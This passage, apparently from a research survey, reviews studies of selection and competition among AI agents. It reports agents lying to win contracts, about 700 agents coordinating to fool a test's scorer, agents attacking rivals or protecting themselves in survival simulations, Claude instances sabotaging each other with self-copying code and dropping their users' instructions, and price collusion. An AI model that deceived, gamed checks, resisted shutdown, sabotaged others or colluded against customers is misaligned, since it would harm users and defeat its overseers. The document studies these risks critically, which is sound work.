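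In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks from the spring of 2026, with a starting balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure to both the agents and the internet. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles meant to exclude bots, so an agent can hardly open the accounts it needs to earn anything. The models were also much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding one they could solve to keep themselves running. Better models may fix this weakness without removing the barriers on websites.

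iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, extended the experiment to about 80,000 agents, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek report. Each agent has a budget of tokens, here meaning credits for computing. When these run out, the agent enters a state called Deep Rest. As SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* explains, it keeps its memory and can resume when it, or a person, obtains more credits. Running out is closer to hibernation than to death, so these agents face weaker selection than Spore.fun's did.

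In September an iLands agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on machine minds, to ask for small paid jobs. Shevlin posted the email online, and Pip earned $20 from someone who saw it. It earned another $50 for describing its own existence, though SMARTmania names Shevlin as the buyer and newmoney names another user. Pip seems to have earned the money through publicity that most of the other 80,000 agents couldn't expect. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, who had received no orders in 26 days, and reports that Tangermann's newsroom had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. In response to complaints, iLands said it had not chosen the recipients or the wording, and it added a way to opt out, according to 24tv.ua's *ИИ-агенты начали просить у людей деньги, иногда выдавая себя за детей*. People's attention is limited,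 and emails like Pip's become much less interesting after the first one.

Newer models may do somewhat better. One developer claimed on X that Gemini 4 Neon, after being told that its owner had died, started about 40 helper agents and won around $5 in online contests within 30 hours. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* relies only on the developer's account. Even if the claim is true, about $4 a day would not cover OpenLife's allowance.

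The strongest evidence that an agent could support itself comes from an older example. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. They also note that some models can now run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. At those rates, an agent could just about pay for itself if its other costs were small and the platform kept paying for mass-produced posts.

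## What selection does to the behaviour of AI agents

Very few AI agents earn enough to cover their own costs, so nobody has been able to watch an open market select among thousands of them. Researchers have built small artificial markets instead. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple one, in which agents earned money by doing arithmetic.

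### A market in arithmetic

Each population had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. They differed only in their system prompts, which the researchers made by asking the same model to rewrite a plain two-sentence instruction to act as an arithmetic service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer.

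An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the software removed it. The software then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent with 1,000 units.

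The researchers never told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback and had no memory. Claude rewrote the prompts, and the researchers never told it which market the prompts were for. Any change in a population therefore had to come from which prompts survived, or from some tendency in the way Claude rewrote them.

To measure that habit, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no money. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times, and these are the averages:

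| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The late prompts in the accuracy market include "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market include "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". A language model does most of its long multiplication in the text it writes, so its answers are largely guesses when it doesn't write out the steps.

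The rise in accuracy from 38 to 67 per cent without selection could be chance, since there were only ten runs (p = 0.117 after correction for the number of tests). It could also mean that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. In that case, part of the improvement in the accuracy market did not come from selection. Final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, and the neutral populations had gone through nearly three times as many rewrites, so the comparison probably understates the effect of selection. The rise in token use in the accuracy market did not differ significantly from the neutral result. In the token market, selection worked against any tendency to elaborate, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

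At first, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. At 37 per cent accuracy, the average agent in the accuracy market lost 215 units a round (100 − 0.63 × 500), and the average agent in the token market lost 209 (100 − 309). Either would go bankrupt in its fifth round. By the end, the average agent in the accuracy market made 70 units a round, while the one in the token market still lost 60 because it wrote more than 100 tokens, the most it could write and still break even. Bankruptcies continued in the token market, which helps to explain why its populations lost so many lineages. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

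The neutral populations also lost two-thirds of their founding lineages by chance alone, and their largest lineage grew from a twentieth of the population to almost a third. Anyone who found one lineage spreading through a real population of agents would need a similar comparison with a neutral population before attributing its spread to selection.

### Correlated traits

No rule in the token market rewarded or punished accuracy. Accuracy fell because it is tied to token use, which selection acted on. Biologists call such traits correlated traits. For example, dairy breeders who selected cows for milk yield alone got cows that gave more milk but were less fertile.

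Plant breeders and evolutionary biologists predict these side effects with an equation that *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out for any number of traits:

Δz = G × β

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradients, β, give the change in an agent's relative fitness when one trait increases by one unit and the others stay the same. G is a table with each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere, which measure how far the inherited parts of two traits vary together.

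With token use as trait 1 and accuracy as trait 2, the equation becomes

change in tokens = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in accuracy = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In each line, the term with the trait's own selection gradient is the direct response to selection, and the other term is the indirect response. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains this distinction for flowers.

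An invented example shows how large the indirect response can be. Suppose the inherited part of token use has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, so G₁₁ is 10,000, and the inherited part of accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so G₂₂ is 900. If the correlation between them is 0.7, G₁₂ is 2,100. Each extra token lowers an agent's relative fitness by 0.3 per cent, so β₁ is −0.003. Accuracy has no direct effect on fitness, so β₂ is 0. In one generation, selection on token use alone lowers average token use by 30 tokens (10,000 × −0.003) and average accuracy by 6.3 percentage points (2,100 × −0.003).

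A buyer can prevent this by paying for accuracy as well. In the example, accuracy stays level if β₂ is 0.007, meaning that each extra percentage point of accuracy raises relative fitness by 0.7 per cent. Token use still falls, but by about 15 tokens per generation instead of 30. Dairy breeders did much the same when they added fertility to their breeding goals.

The results of the two markets give a rough idea of how large a fine for wrong answers would have to be to favour accurate agents. If a market charged for tokens and also fined each wrong answer an amount *F*, an agent like those at the end of the accuracy market would pay 443 + 0.06*F* per answer on average, and one like those at the end of the token market would pay 160 + 0.90*F*. The accurate agent would pay less once *F* exceeded about 337 units. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both charges as a follow-up experiment.

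They also report a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents that completed at least one task, and about 0.8 within each condition. These correlations describe how the agents behaved, which partly reflects luck with particular problems and randomness in the model's output. G covers only what passes from a parent to its offspring, so 0.82 is not the correlation within G. To estimate G, researchers would have to compare parents with their offspring, ideally in the neutral condition. The simple equation also assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average, with no drift in one direction, and Claude's rewrites may not meet that assumption.

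The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that models are more accurate when they write out their working. The experiment therefore shows that selection on price can ruin quality, but not how often two traits are linked this strongly. The harder cases would be those where nobody knows about the link until selection has acted on it.

By the end of the experiment, the agents in the token market were taking money for mostly useless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to the selfish behaviour that the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to favour, but none of the agents was trying to gain anything.

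### Selection, adaptation and training

Researchers have reported several other experiments in which competition made AI agents behave worse. Most of these involve a process other than evolution, though writers often describe them all as evolution.

Suppose half of a population of sales agents lie to customers, and a year later 60 per cent do. Selection can produce this change without altering any agent, if liars leave 1.2 copies each on average and honest agents leave 0.8.

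Individual adaptation produces the same result if one in five honest agents discovers that lying helps it and changes its own notes. Training also produces it if a developer adjusts the weights of the model those agents run on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls training within one model "developmental optimisation" and reserves the idea of selection for what happens between lineages of models.

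The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Preventing agents from editing their own instructions would stop adaptation but would have had no effect in Pilgrim's market, where no agent could edit anything. A developer can test a newly trained model before release, but selection may begin only afterwards, and a harmless model can then end up running mostly under harmful prompts. Stopping that requires changing which agents get copied.

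### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation in *Evolving Deception*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each bidder had a private profile with its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client agent picked the winner based on the bidders' claims, and an auditing agent, which could see the profiles, counted the false claims. GPT-4o played the client and the auditor, and six leading models of 2025 played the bidders. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

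When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and 48 per cent after it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max went from 8 to 44 per cent. The share of turns that contained a false claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points across all six models.

However, even before any rewrite, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. Afterwards they did so in 90 to 98 per cent, and their wins increased at least fourfold. The rise in how often they lied is probably too small to explain all of that increase, so some of it must have come from better pitches.

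Ying and colleagues also had bidders revise their instructions with honesty as the goal, and Gemini then won every contract. They argue that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, because Gemini and Kimi made between 5.3 and 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that revised freely. But by the paper's own definition this number counts falsehoods, so the supposedly honest bidders told more of them, and in fewer turns. This makes it hard to trust the comparison between honest and deceptive strategies, including the finding that deceptive strategies carried over better to nine new scenarios. In those scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a strategy aimed at deception and 67 per cent with one aimed at honesty.

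The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once almost everyone uses it. Testing this would require a population of liars and a few honest newcomers. This experiment had no population and no inheritance, only bidders that each revised themselves once. The clients also never found out whether the winner could do the job, so lying could not damage a bidder's reputation.

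The result is still worrying as evidence of adaptation, because it took only one rewrite and nobody had to ask for dishonesty. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which agents' experience after deployment overrides the good behaviour that developers trained into them. The bidders' own reports also became less reliable. When asked, bidders that revised freely recognised all their false claims, but Gemini and Qwen missed about 30 per cent of theirs when told to aim for deception.

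### Models trained on what audiences liked

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) used selection to change the models' weights. They trained small open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, each with 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 invented characters, who chose between two messages at a time. One training method taught the model to produce more messages like the winners. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

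Training usually helped the models to win, and harmful content increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most quoted result, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the share of Qwen's posts that contained it. After training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. Llama also won more often after the same training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

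The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.4 pitches in a hundred.

Qwen's sales pitches raise another doubt. The first training method raised their win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Since the competitive gain was so small, some of the harm may come from fine-tuning of any kind. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) similarly reports that models became less safe when they trained on material they had generated themselves, and that the damage built up with each step. A model trained on messages picked at random, regardless of which ones won, would serve the same purpose as Pilgrim's neutral condition.

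In the study's test with real people instead of simulated customers, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). A company could therefore have a commercial reason to train a model this way.

The first training method selects among messages rather than models. It discards the losing messages and uses the winning ones to update one model's weights. If companies then copied the models that sold best, selection among models would add to the effect of training, and it would be hard to distinguish the two effects using only sales figures.

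### Cooperation across generations

The experiments described so far looked at how agents treat customers. An older study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether agents would become generous to each other. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

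Over the generations, average resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly for GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude strategy began by donating 40 per cent, while one from the tenth generation began with 62 per cent and gave less to agents that had been stingy. One first-generation GPT-4o strategy began with 20 per cent, and one from the tenth generation began with 6 per cent.

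Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if early generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish that a threshold exists, but if it does, a small difference at the start could determine how a whole population behaves.

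The agents were told to maximise their resources and that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. In the terms of Price's equation, some of the increase may therefore come from transmission, with Claude making strategies more generous as it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes say that their design can't rule this out. All three models are also long out of date, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

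*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much larger populations. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote 9,216 strategies as computer code, half with instructions to be selfish and half with instructions to serve the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude, played games in groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy users who had earned more. In the larger groups, the populations ended up mostly selfish and everyone was worse off.

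One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 units, and if no one does, each gets 1. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back half of its own unit. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, so it loses almost the whole unit. Players were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't reward individual cooperators as Claude's agents had done in the donor game.

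Users in this simulation keep or replace an assistant without looking at how it works, as many people probably would. The finding suggests that users' choices could make assistants more selfish even if no developer trained them to be.

### Survival in simulated worlds

If agents already differ in how hard they try to stay alive, selection could make the more determined ones common. Some researchers have looked for such differences in simulated worlds where agents need energy to survive.

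Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and making a copy used 150. Agents could find energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. Nobody told them to survive or reproduce. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini made copies anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially.

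In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the two Claude models and the other OpenAI models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

These differences are striking, but the percentages and their reported spread fit just six trials per model. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate dropped from 83 to 17 per cent, which would mean from five of six trials to one of six. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, it counts against a fixed survival instinct, because one remark about the setting was enough to change the behaviour. The instructions also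 told agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for the attack, but models are trained on many stories in which characters who are about to die fight back, so the talk of dying may still have influenced the agents.

Another test asked agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, almost all the models obeyed every time. When it crossed poison that would soon kill them, four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials. The researchers see this as self-preservation overriding a task. However, the models that always obeyed advanced fewer than 7 steps on average, against about 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests the poison stopped them before they finished. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have a reason to avoid dying on the way.

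The level of scarcity may also matter. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in a similar world, varying how much food they needed each turn. In the main series of runs, the agents made 11 or 12 trades when food needs were low, 29 when they were moderate and 8 when they were highest, where most agents died quickly. In a separate run with about twice the highest food needs of the main series, the game lasted only five turns and no agent traded. Nearly every setting was run only once, so the peak could be due to chance. These agents also attacked each other dozens of times, unlike the Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's test, so a model's aggression in one simulated world is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

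*Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a larger set of tests, with 1,000 cases in which individual models do realistic jobs and face crises such as a planned shutdown. It finds that leading models may take risky actions to protect themselves.

All these studies measure what models do when their survival is at stake, before any selection has occurred. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, every agent in a run had the same system prompt and could remember only the last three steps, so a parent had almost nothing of its own to pass on. *TerraLingua* is closer to an evolving population, because offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with small mutations, and agents need energy to reproduce. Researchers could use it to test whether cautious or aggressive personalities spread, by comparing ordinary runs with runs in which the agents that reproduce are chosen at random.

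### From twenty agents to a real market

A population of 20 is so small that luck can hide weak selection. A standard model from population genetics gives the chance that one new variant eventually takes over a population of *N*, if its members leave *r* times as many copies as the others:

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

In a population of 20, a variant with no advantage has a 5 per cent chance of taking over, and one with a 1 per cent advantage has a 5.5 per cent chance. Ten runs are too few to detect that difference. In a population of 10,000, the same advantage raises the chance roughly a hundredfold, from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. Small experiments can therefore reveal only strong selection, and a large market might respond to cost differences far too small to matter in Pilgrim's.

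Selection outside a laboratory would also be less precise. Pilgrim and colleagues' software calculated every agent's profit exactly and copied only from the top five. In practice, people might keep an agent because it came with their office software, or copy one because a friend recommended it. This would weaken the link between a trait and the number of copies, making β smaller.

The agents in Pilgrim's market didn't have to manage or pay for their own replication either. The software filled every vacancy immediately and gave each newcomer 1,000 units, which came to about 50,000 units over a typical run of the token market. Without that subsidy, only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens per answer could have saved enough for a copy at these prices.

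## How competing agents treat one another

The agents in Pilgrim's market sold answers to the same buyer but could not interact directly. Agents that share a computer, a marketplace or a code base can steal from each other, live off each other's work, trade favours, or agree to overcharge everyone else.

### Five kinds of relation

Ecologists sort relations between species by who gains and who loses. Competitors both lose, because each would do better without the other. Predators and parasites gain by harming another species. In mutualism, both species gain. Collusion has no standard place in this scheme, because it harms someone outside the relation. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it as "secretive cooperation that harms another party".

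| Relation | Possible form among AI agents | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Two agents bid for the same customers | The customers an agent wins are worth more than the price cuts needed to win them |
| Predation | An agent takes over a rival's server or empties its wallet | The likely haul exceeds the cost of trying, including the risk of retaliation |
| Parasitism | An agent runs its requests through another agent's paid account | Using the host is cheaper than paying, and the host stays in business |
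| Mutual benefit | Two agents check each other's work | Each gains more than its own help costs, and cheats lose future help |
| Collusion | Rival sellers all keep their prices high | A share of the high profits over time is worth more than undercutting once |

A raid that takes $50 from a rival and works one time in ten brings in $5 per attempt on average. It is profitable only if an attempt costs less than $5, including the risk that the raider loses its own account. A parasite has a reason to take little, because if it bankrupts its host it has to find another. In Tierra, parasites declined when hosts became scarce.

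The boundaries are not sharp. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes sellers that come close to preying on slower rivals. Standard pricing algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. Language-model agents adapted faster and made money by undercutting those algorithms while they were still learning. The agents lost most of this advantage against algorithms that could work out from a rival's price what every other price would have earned.

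### When cooperation lasts

Suppose two agents regularly check each other's work. A proper check costs the checker $1 and saves the other agent $3, so each gains $2 per exchange if both do it. If only one does, it loses $1 and the other gains $3. If neither does, neither gains anything.

In a single exchange, skipping is always better. If the agents may meet again, the outcome depends on the probability of another exchange, δ. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then never deals with it again. Continued cooperation is worth

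2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth $3 once. Cooperation is therefore stable if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which means that δ must be at least 1/3. If δ is 0.6, cooperation is worth $5 and neither agent has a reason to cheat.

For other payoffs, let *T* be the gain from cheating a cooperative partner, *R* the gain when both cooperate, and *P* the gain when neither does. The condition is then

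δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Fast copying makes this condition harder to meet. If an agent can double its money before the next exchange by spending it on copies, a dollar now is worth two dollars then, so the agent should count the next exchange at half its value. This lowers the effective δ from 0.6 to 0.3. Cooperation is then worth only $2.86, so cheating earns more. Once there are no new customers or spare hardware, extra copies earn nothing and future exchanges regain their full weight, so cooperation should be easier to sustain in a crowded environment than in an expanding one.

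Cheap changes of identity do more damage. Suppose a cheat can open a new account for *k* dollars and return as a stranger. If it cheats every time, it makes 3 − *k* dollars per exchange, while an honest agent makes $2. Cheating is then more profitable than honesty whenever a new account costs less than $1, however likely the agents are to meet again.

The other agents could require every newcomer to do one check without getting one in return. A new identity would then cost at least $1, which removes the gain from cheating, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too, and a fast-copying population consists largely of newcomers. Agents in such a population also have to decide whether a copy inherits its parent's reputation. If it doesn't, one copy can cheat while the rest of its lineage keeps a good reputation.

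Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) makes a similar point about today's agents, which enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In one of its several experiments with groups of Claude models, the agents played a repeated game of this type and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

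The calculation shows when cooperation can last, but not whether agents will cooperate. Bichler and colleagues point out that repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, and that which one a group reaches depends on how its members learn.

### Failures between agents with the same goal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between AI agents into three types. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, such as in a market.

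Copies of one model tend to coordinate poorly because they often have the same ideas. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them each started a separate line of work under the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Agents also had difficulty pooling information. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four some of the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice, and those known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models.

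Agents do better when their tasks are separate and they can still learn from each other. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working alone found 21. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team used about four times as much computing and could choose where to search. In code that both searched, they found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing. But only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the team helped mainly by looking in different places.

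### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested conflict between copies of the same model, in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers started three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite the same server software on a fourth machine. Each had to use a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), so at most one could succeed. The instances initially had no information about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model.

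Instances of every tested model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, and the sabotage escalated to hostile code that copied itself. Some disguised their code as another instance's.

Anthropic reports that the conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one instance locking out the others or were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In some runs, all but one of the instances gave up. Anthropic does not report how many runs involved self-copying code.

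The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, one instance locked out the others, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. On a system that people relied on, the lockout might have done damage before it was reversed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and can take forceful action more quickly.

The researchers did not test any remedies. Only the choice of model is known to have changed the outcome, and the models differ in too many ways to tell why. Truces came when instances realised that the others had contradictory instructions and were not hostile. The instances then explained themselves, removed their hostile code and often asked for a person to intervene. An obvious next experiment would therefore be to warn all three at the start that others might have conflicting instructions.

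Some of the truces are also troubling because the agents made a decision that belonged to the people who gave them the tasks, though this was better than sabotage. In several runs, Mythos 5 instances agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust instance looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two instances abandoned their users' instructions.

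These instances had identical weights but did not act as allies. Each was trying to do what its user had asked. This fits Hammond and colleagues' warning that aligning each agent with its own user can't prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had compatible goals and cooperated on a large scale. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

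OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each one to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and set up a message board on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

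The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The agents adopted words for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another trusted a signature without checking it.

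Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others. The repeated-game calculation can't explain this, since an agent about to shut down has no future exchanges to protect. METR didn't notice agents free-riding on the work of others. Some of the agents that helped believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping. One researcher said OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether that training caused the behaviour.

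This was coordination among similar copies, not evolution. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI started these agents, and METR doesn't describe any that made further copies of itself. Helping others therefore had no effect on how many descendants an agent left, so Lewontin's third condition, differential reproduction, was missing. The agents' shared weights and similar tasks are enough to explain why they behaved alike.

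In an evolving population, self-sacrifice would have to survive selection. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c

where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For exact copies, *r* is 1, so an agent could give up its chance of leaving one copy if this allowed its fellow copies to leave two more. On a board open to unrelated lineages, much of the benefit would go to strangers and *r* would be lower. The agents' generosity in July is therefore poor evidence of how competing lineages would treat each other.

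The habits on the message board came closer to evolving than the agents did. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. Such habits can vary and spread by imitation without any change in the agents' weights. METR traced too few cases to show why some habits spread and others didn't.

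The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They caught it making several errors and worry that its summaries exaggerate how well the agents worked together.

### Sellers that keep prices high

The Hugging Face agents were not rivals, but sellers can collude even though each could gain by undercutting the others. The condition for stable cooperation applies here too. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of *M* per round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts them takes all of *M* once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Here *T* is *M*, *R* is *M/n* and *P* is zero, so high prices are stable if

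δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and eight need at least 0.875. Rapid copying could therefore weaken a cartel by adding sellers. Identities that are easy to create would also help its members cheat on each other, which in this case is good for customers.

Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Collusion without an explicit agreement is called tacit collusion.

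Earlier pricing algorithms could also learn to collude, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Language models work immediately, and they needn't be large to collude. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents started with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level, yet an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters was enough to produce tacit collusion in a market run for 300 rounds.

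Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when software improves the instructions given to two agents selling competing products. Each agent saw the other's prices but not its costs, sales or profits. After each round of simulated markets, another language model reviewed the records and rewrote the prompt that both agents shared. Tian forbade that model to pass secrets through the prompt.

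The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before their prompts were rewritten. After three rewrites, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a joint monopoly. The final prompts included advice to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid ties. The sellers behaved similarly in markets not used to optimise the prompts.

The evidence for the improvement is weak. Total profit did not change significantly. The distance from monopoly profit was significantly smaller after the third rewrite than at the start (p = 0.03), but if all three rewrites were compared with the start, a standard correction would raise the p-value to about 0.09. The two rivals also shared a prompt, revised by one optimiser that saw both sets of records, which makes them more like shops with the same pricing consultant than independent competitors. Because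 the optimiser revised one prompt instead of choosing among competing variants, the experiment can't show whether selection would favour collusion.

Other studies suggest that collusion depends heavily on how people set up the agents. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. In another set-up, agents saw only a summary of past results and periodically chose a range of prices with a probability for each. When these agents competed with each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

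Some differences between sellers can also help customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level when both were patient, but only 10 per cent when one was less patient. Differences in model size raised prices, however, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Many agents may share a model, so a market could look competitive even when its sellers are alike enough to collude.

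### Moltbook and the people behind it

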